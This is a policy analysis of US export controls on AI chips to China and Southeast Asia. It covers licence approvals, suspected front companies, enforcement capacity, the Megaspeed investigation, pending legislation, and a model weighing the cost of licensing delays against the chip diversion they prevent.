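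The effect on military use is even harder to judge from this evidence. A six-month gap on programming and mathematics tests does not imply any particular gap in drones, cyber operations or intelligence analysis, where secret data, equipment and training matter a great deal. The Carnegie Endowment found that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought access to restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. These attempts show interest, but not how the entities would have used the chips or whether they could have managed without them.

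An army that wants to use a good Chinese model also doesn't have to train one. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Mozilla gives the example of a system with 64 or more AI chips. Even if the chips were B300s, 64 of them would total about 3.5 million TPP, less than a third of the Remote Access Rule's threshold.

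## How licences are decided and enforced

How much licensing holds Chinese developers back depends on how carefully BIS decides applications and whether it checks what buyers do afterwards. The government normally keeps applications confidential. But on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published records of applications to sell H200-class chips to China. He used a power in the Export Control Reform Act that lets the committee release licensing information when secrecy would harm the national interest.

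### The H200 licences

Companies asked to ship 3.4 million of these chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications, as Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports. That is about 26 per cent, but BIS may still have been considering some of the other applications.

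Four of the buyers are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These 272,000 chips are 31 per cent of the total.

Some of the largest approvals appear by manufacturer in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*:

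| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia H200s | AMD MI325Xs |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | about 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none reported |

The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that officials capped the number of chips each manufacturer could sell to each customer. If so, a customer could double its allowance by buying from two manufacturers, which would explain why DiDi, a ride-hailing company, got approval for more chips than Alibaba. A cap of 75,000 H200s is also high. Together they have a TPP of about 1.19 billion, 99 times the amount of rented computing power at which the Remote Access Rule requires a licence.

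Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called the share going to Pentagon-listed companies "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India. The Pentagon's list does not by itself bar a company from receiving American goods. The January 2026 rule uses a narrower test of whether the recipient is a military user. But to approve these sales, BIS had to trust assurances about civilian use from companies that the Pentagon had publicly tied to the Chinese military.

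The Commerce Department replied that its licensing follows the January rule. Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". AMD said it complies with US export law.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been much stricter with companies on its own Entity List. Its *Annual Report to Congress* counts 16 new licences for them in the last nine months of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration, which is a large fall even allowing for the difference in time.

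### Approved is not shipped

Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. About ten companies had clearance by May, but none had received an H200, and the committee's records list the large orders as "not shipped". According to Legis1, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told the committee in July that a very small quantity had shipped, although officials had approved about $10 billion worth.

Shipments then increased for a while. If the $2.4 billion of chips Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October were all licensed H200s, they would make up about a quarter of that $10 billion. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s there.

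Beijing's reluctance to let the chips in caused much of the delay in early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. The low shipment volume is therefore poor evidence that American licensing was strict.

### Two companies with empty offices

Nvidia's applications named two little-known Chinese companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, which were to assemble the chips into servers. Mast said that "both are fake companies" and called them fronts for smuggling. In its written statement, the committee called them only "possible chip-smuggling fronts".

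New York Times reporters visited New Matrix's listed address in Beijing and found an empty, unfinished space. The property managers had no record of the company, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). New Matrix was about 17 months old, and its three main owners have connections to Wise Road, a private equity fund that the US government blacklisted in 2024 for helping Beijing acquire chip technology. The office of Maginfra, the company with suspected ties to Inspur, was also empty.

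None of this proves that either company smuggled anything, and there is no public evidence that licensed chips went missing on their premises. But an assembler receives the chips before the approved user does, so a dishonest one could send them elsewhere. It is unclear who the two companies' customers were. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, doubts that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia is doing enough to ensure that buyers follow the licence terms.

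Visiting the offices before approving the companies would have taken little effort and shown that the offices were empty. A visit would not have revealed who controlled the companies, but it would have given a licensing officer a good reason to ask.

### Applications for Southeast Asia

ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. ChinaTalk found in the committee's records that BIS returned all of these applications without action, meaning it neither approved nor denied them. A count of formal refusals would therefore miss them.

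The chips would have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS was thus willing to license tens of thousands of H200s for ByteDance in China but declined to decide on the company's requests for Southeast Asia. That fits the January rule, but it is odd for security, because American officials can visit a data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in China and have more influence over its suppliers.

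### Staff, budget and visits

Kessler asked Congress for far more enforcement staff in July. "The problem now is that our enforcement resources are spread too thin," said Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, adding that officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The request would increase BIS's staff and spending as follows:

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
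| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The figures for the whole bureau come from Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Congress had not approved the request by late November, although the fiscal year began in October.

Export control officers are the officials who matter most for chips abroad. They work from US embassies and check that goods are where the buyer said they would be. Counts vary, perhaps because some include vacant posts or other staff. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said at a hearing early in 2026 that there were 11 (Kamlager-Dove, in *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*). Mint gives eight for 2025, with 20 expected by the end of 2026. Southeast Asia has had only one, in Singapore, and BIS is adding officers in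 Malaysia and Thailand. The number Kessler wants has also grown quickly. In June 2025 he wanted 30, according to an amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026).

In fiscal year 2025 BIS carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, and its officers abroad did about 88 per cent of them. With 11 officers, that is

0.88 × 1,840 ÷ 11 ≈ 147 checks each,

or almost three a week. These checks covered every kind of controlled product, not just AI chips, so an officer could not have spent long on each. Only 54 took place before BIS had decided on a licence, while it was handling about 30,500 applications a year. The other 1,786 took place after the goods had shipped. A later check can lead to a prosecution but seldom recovers the chips.

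BIS expects the Remote Access Rule to bring about a hundred more applications a year. That estimate seems low, since Malaysia alone has approved 117 data-centre projects, though the exemption for American companies will cover some of them. The new applications will also be harder to assess than most, because officials will have to find out who owns a data centre's tenants, and perhaps what those tenants are running.

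More money may not be enough without better planning. In *Export Controls* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, recommended that BIS plan its workforce better. BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). BIS officials replied that unpredictable funding discouraged them from forecasting beyond the next annual budget.

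### What the penalties show

BIS says its enforcement has become much tougher, citing a rise in civil and criminal penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A few large settlements account for much of that increase. Of the $108 million in administrative penalties in 2025, $95 million came from Cadence, which makes chip-design software. Kessler told Congress that BIS had doubled the 2025 administrative total by July 2026, but a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, would account for that by itself.

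Neither settlement concerned AI chips, but they may still deter large American chip exporters by giving them more reason to fear a fine. They will probably not deter shell companies.

Criminal cases are more relevant to smugglers. In November the Commerce and Justice departments said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

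### The Megaspeed inquiry

BIS began investigating Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, in 2024. In June 2025 its agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. These facts come from a statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, which MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises.

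Press reports citing unnamed officials describe what happened in between. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the investigators to ask for a meeting, saying that Kessler had given him permission to contact them. They declined, partly because Nvidia might become a subject of the investigation. When they forwarded the email to Kessler, he told them to follow the regulations (IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*). BIS employees were also told to send any request involving Nvidia through Kessler, a restriction that applied to no other company (Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*).

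BIS paused its work in late 2025 at the Justice Department's request. Prosecutors often want a regulator to stand back while they build a criminal case, so the pause is not suspicious in itself. The reporting does not establish that Nvidia caused it. Nvidia says it contacted officials to provide information and seek guidance, and the Commerce Department says it followed the regulations.

The delay in putting Megaspeed on the Entity List is harder to explain, since a listing needs no conviction. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that other agencies proposed the listing and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted it for months. BIS acted on 23 November 2026, after the company had become a national scandal. Jensen Huang had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, whom some US officials suspect of working for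 Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and no court has ruled on it. Lau and colleagues report that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board.

Other cases may have stalled. Four people familiar with the Commerce Department's enforcement work told CBS that dozens of investigations involving Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025. One put the number at 50 or 60. The four blamed Kessler and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and said that frustrated investigators took leads to the FBI. A spokesman for Lutnick called the claim that he interfered "completely false" (CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). The accusation rests on anonymous sources, and the charges against 17 people show that some cases went ahead, though the FBI may have kept those cases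 going.

CBS also reports that the Commerce Department added no companies to its blacklist for 18 months before it listed Megaspeed. BIS's annual report records additions in September 2025, so the gap was probably closer to 14 months. Some members of Congress suspect that the administration held off on new listings to protect its trade truce with Beijing.

### Who directs BIS

In January 2026, Nvidia's Teter told more than a dozen officials who were writing the H200 terms that he had met Trump and Jensen Huang, and said of Trump, "He wants this to go fast", according to Freedom Bunker. Presidents are entitled to set export policy, and Trump was open about wanting to sell H200s to China, but it is more unusual for the seller to tell officials what the president wants.

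The Remote Access Rule, by contrast, tightened controls at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS has not explained why others wrote it. Bessent's remark about Megaspeed suggests that the Treasury wanted stricter enforcement than the Commerce Department was providing.

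BIS will decide the licences, and without published criteria it could approve very few or very many. According to ChinaTalk, it is uncertain whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule at all after Trump intervened on Huang's behalf.

Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. The committee has authorised a subpoena in case he changes his mind, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers vow to subpoena Lutnick if he backs out of testimony*. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, have promised more investigations when they take control in January.

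### What Congress would change

Mast's original AI OVERWATCH Act would have required BIS to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China, and would have allowed Congress to block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

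The bill copies the procedure for reviewing major arms sales. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that Laura Loomer, a conservative activist, complained that it would give Congress a veto over the president, and that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a similar criticism. Congress would rarely have been able to use that power, because the president can veto a joint resolution and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. The notice to Congress might have mattered more, because if it had applied to H200s, lawmakers would have heard about New Matrix before BIS approved it and could have asked who owned the company.

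The version now attached to the annual defence bill instead relies on the 18-month ban on Blackwell-class sales to China and the remote-access provisions that Eastland describes. The White House added provisions on overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times. These provisions might give BIS the explicit power over rentals that it has asked Congress for.

The ban would have little immediate effect, because Trump already opposes selling Blackwells to China. For 18 months, it would stop him or his officials from allowing those sales if they changed their minds. H200s are a generation older, so BIS could apparently keep licensing them case by case, through the process used to approve the 879,868 chips.

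The package also includes the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, and let the US government impose controls on foreign companies if talks with those allies failed. Negotiators have softened the bill so that firms such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than face a complete ban.

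A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that all three measures should stay out of the defence bill. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and says that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. His example shows how a control can outlast its usefulness. It applies less well to AI chips in 2026, because buyers who want to avoid American chips have so few alternatives. He cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI chips in the first half of the year, but those went to customers in China.

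By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include all three measures in the defence bill, and they expected to publish the final version within days. Both chambers must still pass it and the president must sign it. The bill would not fund the new officers BIS wants, which depends on the separate budget request, but the Chip Security Act would give the bureau another set of rules to write and enforce.

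## What delay costs and what diversion it prevents

A slow licensing decision costs the buyer money even if BIS eventually approves every chip. The buyer has to pay for a building and staff while it waits, and its tenants may go elsewhere. Whether that cost is worth bearing depends on how many chips the licence requirement keeps out of China.

### Ninety days on paper

Under BIS's policies, a licence decision should normally take no more than 90 days. Sean Stein, who heads the US-China Business Council, says some cases have waited more than a year, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026). In August 2026, the council surveyed 31 American firms that sell to China, and 95 per cent reported delays. The council represents companies that want more trade with China, and firms with stalled applications had more reason to answer, so the survey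 is weak evidence about a typical wait. But ChinaTalk, which favours tighter controls, also says processing times have risen steeply in the last few years.

These figures cover all kinds of goods. For AI chips, the only evidence is from individual cases. Nvidia said the licensing process for its H200 chips took more than half a year, and the Gulf companies waited six months after their deals were announced for the first approvals.

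Kate Koren, who left BIS in January and now works at CSIS, traces the delays to October 2025, when President Trump met Xi Jinping. She thinks the administration has since wavered between protecting technology and promoting sales, leaving BIS's leaders unsure what to approve. One current and two former employees told NPR that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, personally screens every application. He can hardly read them all closely, because BIS handles about 30,500 a year, which would give him roughly four minutes for each. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026) reports that BIS has asked Congress for money to hire engineers and technical experts for its licensing reviews. But more staff will only partly reduce the delays if the difficult applications all wait for Kessler.

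BIS expects the Remote Access Rule to add about a hundred licence applications a year, only one for every 300 it already handles. The timing is a bigger problem. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days to get a licence, and BIS is normally supposed to decide an application within the same 90 days. An operator that applies on the first day could get its answer on the last, and one that applies later needs BIS to decide in less than 90 days.

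A long wait also does not mean that BIS has checked an application carefully. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports only 54 end-use checks before licensing in fiscal year 2025, so most of the waiting time is evidently not spent on these visits. BIS could therefore probably decide many applications faster without allowing more chips to be diverted.

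For many products, sellers also lose the sale to a competitor when a licence is delayed. The commentary *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) cites the same council's survey, in which 82 per cent of the delayed firms knew of a Chinese or other non-American supplier ready to take the order. Buyers of advanced AI chips have far fewer alternatives, so most of them will have to wait.

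### Nvidia stops shipping

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro passed this on to their customers, according to three people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Nvidia declined to comment. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said he could not confirm the reports, according to The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions*.

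Nobody has said how long the halt will last. The Wall Street Journal expects shipments to resume once Nvidia has tightened its vetting of partners in the region, according to Diario TI's *NVIDIA suspende envíos de servidores a cuatro países del sudeste asiático*. Malaysian and Singaporean buyers now also need a licence, so better vetting alone would not be enough for them. If the halt also covers American cloud companies, which do not need a licence under the five-country rule, Nvidia is being more cautious than the law requires.

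Some of that caution comes from not knowing what BIS wants. "There's this new rule but no guidance on execution," an executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times, adding that nobody knew how to apply for the licence. Clear instructions would take BIS little effort to write and would not help smugglers much.

However, a lost deal counts as a cost of delay only if BIS would eventually have approved the buyer. Aolani, the Singaporean cloud company, had planned to rent computing power to ByteDance. Some of its bankers have now stopped issuing about $500 million of credit, and ByteDance may drop the deal. This hurts Aolani, but the rule is meant to prevent such deals.

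Some of these buyers have nothing to do with data centres. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to phone makers such as Xiaomi because of the new restrictions on foundries. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually, but thinks the agency's slowness could disrupt China's smartphone supply.

### Lenders and economists

The rating agency Fitch expects data-centre investment in Asia-Pacific to "slow and become more selective". ANI's *US Chip Restrictions to Slow Asia-Pacific Data Centre Investments* reports that Fitch is most worried about neoclouds, which have to keep expensive chips in use to pay their debts. Those with Chinese tenants could offer discounts to attract other customers, or keep using their old chips without being able to upgrade. Companies that own only the building are safer for now because they have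 long contracts for space and power, but they would suffer if their tenants ran out of money.

Fitch also warns about data centres that are complete except for their chips, because their owners have already spent heavily on construction and can't earn anything back until the chips arrive. Lenders will make more checks and may withhold money from projects whose chips or customers are in doubt, according to Boursorama's *Selon Fitch, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques vont ralentir*.

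A banker in Kuala Lumpur told The Straits Times (*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026) that his institution had put new data-centre deals on hold, and that it could take the industry three to six months to get more clarity. Among data-centre companies, DayOne has paused its plans to go public and AirTrunk has postponed raising $1.5 billion in Singapore. One former project manager thinks up to half of the region's signed future capacity may never be built. But he also says operators had reserved more electricity than they needed to lock in the price, so some of that capacity might not have been built anyway. An official in Johor expects delays but no widespread cancellations.

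Forecasts for the whole economy are fairly mild. In its worst case, CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027, The Straits Times reports. This case assumes that data-centre operations are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. The loss would be about twice the 0.09 points that another bank, RHB, expects if the United States imposes a 25 per cent tariff, according to Xinhua's *Impact of U.S. tariffs on Malaysia's GDP likely to be limited* (2026).

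Morgan Stanley is more pessimistic. It thinks growth in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand could be about 0.2 points lower in both 2027 and 2028, and has cut its forecast of the region's data-centre capacity by 15 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Sees Asean Stock Opportunity Despite US Chip Curb* (2026). It still expects the slowdown to be temporary. Maybank cites the rule as a risk but forecasts growth of 4.9 per cent for Malaysia in 2027, and the research firm BMI has just raised its forecast from 4.5 to 4.8 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Economists see resilient growth outlook for Malaysia* (2026). Even CIMB's worst case would therefore reduce a year's growth in Malaysia by only about a twenty-fifth.

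Growth figures leave out much of what investors lose from delays. Imports do not count towards GDP, so Malaysia's GDP changes little if a company buys $2 billion worth of American chips next year instead of this year, even though the delay matters a great deal to the company.

### Who gains

The rule most clearly benefits American cloud companies, which can keep filling data centres in the five countries as long as their suppliers file monthly reports. CGS International, a brokerage, expects them to benefit, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. American companies account for about 30 per cent of the 8.4 gigawatts of electricity that data centres in Malaysia had contracted by June. CGS found it less clear who would use the rest.

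Local firms that work for American companies will also do well. Malaysian builders won a record 18.2 billion ringgit ($4.4 billion) of data-centre contracts in 2026. Kenanga Investment Bank expects little harm to the builders it follows, because their clients are mostly companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft (The Business Times, *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*, 2026). Morgan Stanley thinks American demand could fill some of the gap that Chinese companies leave.

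Data-centre landlords can favour tenants who are exempt from licensing. Serene Nah of Digital Realty, which has 50 megawatts to fill in Singapore, said it might prefer companies that can import chips more easily under the new rules. A Singaporean start-up could thus lose its place in a data centre before BIS has looked at its application.

Other countries may gain as well. The Singaporean bank DBS expects some investment to move to places with fewer regulatory hurdles. Since chips are scarce, a server that cannot go to Johor will probably go to a buyer elsewhere, so the world would lose much less computing power than Malaysia would.

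### An illustration with 50,000 chips

A hypothetical data centre orders 50,000 chips at $40,000 each, roughly the price of a B300, and plans to use them for five years. The chips cost $2 billion, so a year's use is worth $400 million. If licensing leaves them idle for six months, the data centre loses about $200 million of use.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the chips would have been diverted without licensing, and that licensing cuts this to 2 per cent. It then keeps back 4,000 chips, at a cost of

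$200 million ÷ 4,000 = $50,000 each.

The size of the order makes no difference to the cost per chip, which is

price × (months of delay ÷ 60) ÷ fall in the diversion rate.

The table varies the delay and the original diversion rate, assuming that licensing always prevents four-fifths of diversion, as in the example:

| Diversion without licensing | 1 month's delay | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
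|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $83,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 3% | $28,000 | $83,000 | $167,000 | $333,000 |
| 10% | $8,300 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 25% | $3,300 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Judging how much delay licensing is worth requires a value for keeping a chip out of China, and the price Chinese buyers pay gives a rough estimate. A rack of B300s sold in China in October for about 4.7 times the international price, which would make a $40,000 chip worth about $187,000. By that measure, licensing is worth a delay of a year or more if a tenth of the chips would otherwise be diverted, but only a little over two months if 1 per cent would be.

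That price comes from a single sale and measures what the chip is worth to a Chinese buyer, which may be very different from the harm to American security. Another way to value withholding the 4,000 chips is by the lead it preserves. The chips equal about 13,600 H100s, or 0.3 per cent of the computing power that the Institute for Progress (IFP) attributes to China. IFP's figures work out to about 3.25 months of lead for each doubling of the American advantage, so withholding these chips would add about ten hours. At $200 million for ten hours, an extra month would cost about $14 billion. That might seem cheap to somebody who expects the next few years of AI development to decide the balance of power, but not to somebody who expects China to catch up anyway.

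People will keep disagreeing about that value, but the diversion rate is a matter of fact, and it changes the cost per chip more than anything else in the table. While BIS can look up its own delays, nobody knows how many chips a given group of buyers would divert without licensing, or how many of those diversions licensing would prevent.

A rough figure for Southeast Asia is possible. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and more than nine-tenths of the diversions it lists involved Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. DBS puts the five countries in the new rule at 7 to 9 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to The Business Times. If they have about the same share of its AI chips, the proportion of chips diverted there was around

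2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 8) ≈ 25 per cent.

Epoch AI's confidence interval would put it anywhere between 13 and 45 per cent, and the region's share of AI chips could differ from its share of all data centres. Even so, diversion in the region seems to have been common enough to justify quite long delays, if licensing prevents most of it. If smugglers moved to other countries and licensing prevented only a fifth of diversion, a year's delay would cost $160,000 per chip instead of $40,000.

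The $200 million figure is uncertain. Chips earn most when they are new, so spreading their cost evenly over five years probably understates the loss from the first six months. But if Nvidia sells the chips to somebody else during the wait, the buyer loses only the income its empty building would have earned. A buyer that can apply a year before the building is ready may lose nothing.

### Getting chips out faster

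An average diversion rate also hides large differences between buyers. For example, ten operators might order 5,000 chips each, with nine diverting 1 per cent of them and the tenth diverting 91 per cent, for the same average of 10 per cent. If BIS delayed all ten for six months, it would prevent the diversion of 4,000 chips at a cost of $200 million. If it knew which operator to delay, it could delay only that one and prevent the diversion of 3,640 chips for $20 million, about nine-tenths of the benefit for a tenth of the cost.

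For a single order of 50,000 chips, the main ways to speed up licensing would compare with an ordinary six-month licence as follows. These figures are illustrative too:

| Method | Average delay | Lost use | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | 6 months | $200 million | Speed |
| Operator approved in advance | None | None | A fresh look at each order |
| Decision within 30 days | 1 month | $33 million | Time to investigate difficult cases |
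| Five monthly deliveries | 3 months | $100 million | A full cluster at the start |
| Licence only for large orders | 6 months | $200 million | Control over small buyers |

Approving an operator in advance saves the most time, because BIS can vet it while its data centre is still being built, but BIS may trust the wrong operator. Megaspeed was once the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and had about 86,000 of them in its data centres, so an inspector would have found a real business. To notice anything wrong, BIS would have had to investigate Megaspeed's owners and compare the number of chips the company had bought with the number it held. BIS would also have to keep checking operators after approving them, since an honest one can be sold to new owners.

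Validated end user status worked this way until BIS abolished it for data centres in November. The exemption for American companies in the five countries is a partial substitute, but it depends on where a company is headquartered rather than on its conduct. It covers an American operator with no record but not a Malaysian one with an excellent record.

Exempting small orders from licensing would not help a buyer of 50,000 chips, but it would spare hospitals and universities the wait and give officials more time for large orders. BIS abolished the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small buyers in November. A new exemption would have the same weakness, because smugglers could split a large purchase among shell companies. A lower limit would make splitting purchases more tedious, but it would also leave fewer honest buyers exempt.

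The effect of a deadline for decisions depends on what happens when time runs out. If applications are then approved automatically, an overworked BIS will let through some of the cases that most needed attention. If they lapse, the deadline turns a slow answer into a refusal. BIS could also return an application without action, as it did with ByteDance's and Alibaba's requests for Southeast Asia, so the applicant has to start again. The 30-day limit for decisions on the UAE's approved list is more manageable because it applies to a few companies rather than every shipment.

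Publishing the criteria would help applicants prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its criteria for sales to China in January, but did not do so for the new remote-access licences in November. Publication reduces the regulator's discretion somewhat and lets dishonest applicants learn what to fake. It also does not guarantee quick decisions, as the wait for the H200 licences showed.

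Staged deliveries let a data centre start work before BIS has finished checking it. In the table, the first 10,000 chips arrive after one month and the last after five, so the average wait is three months. A dishonest operator could divert at most 10,000 chips before the first inspection. Staged delivery suits a company that runs a chatbot, which can earn money from each batch as it arrives. A developer that needs all 50,000 chips for one training run gains only a month compared with the ordinary licence. Inspectors would also have to make four visits on time, in a region where BIS has had a single export control officer.
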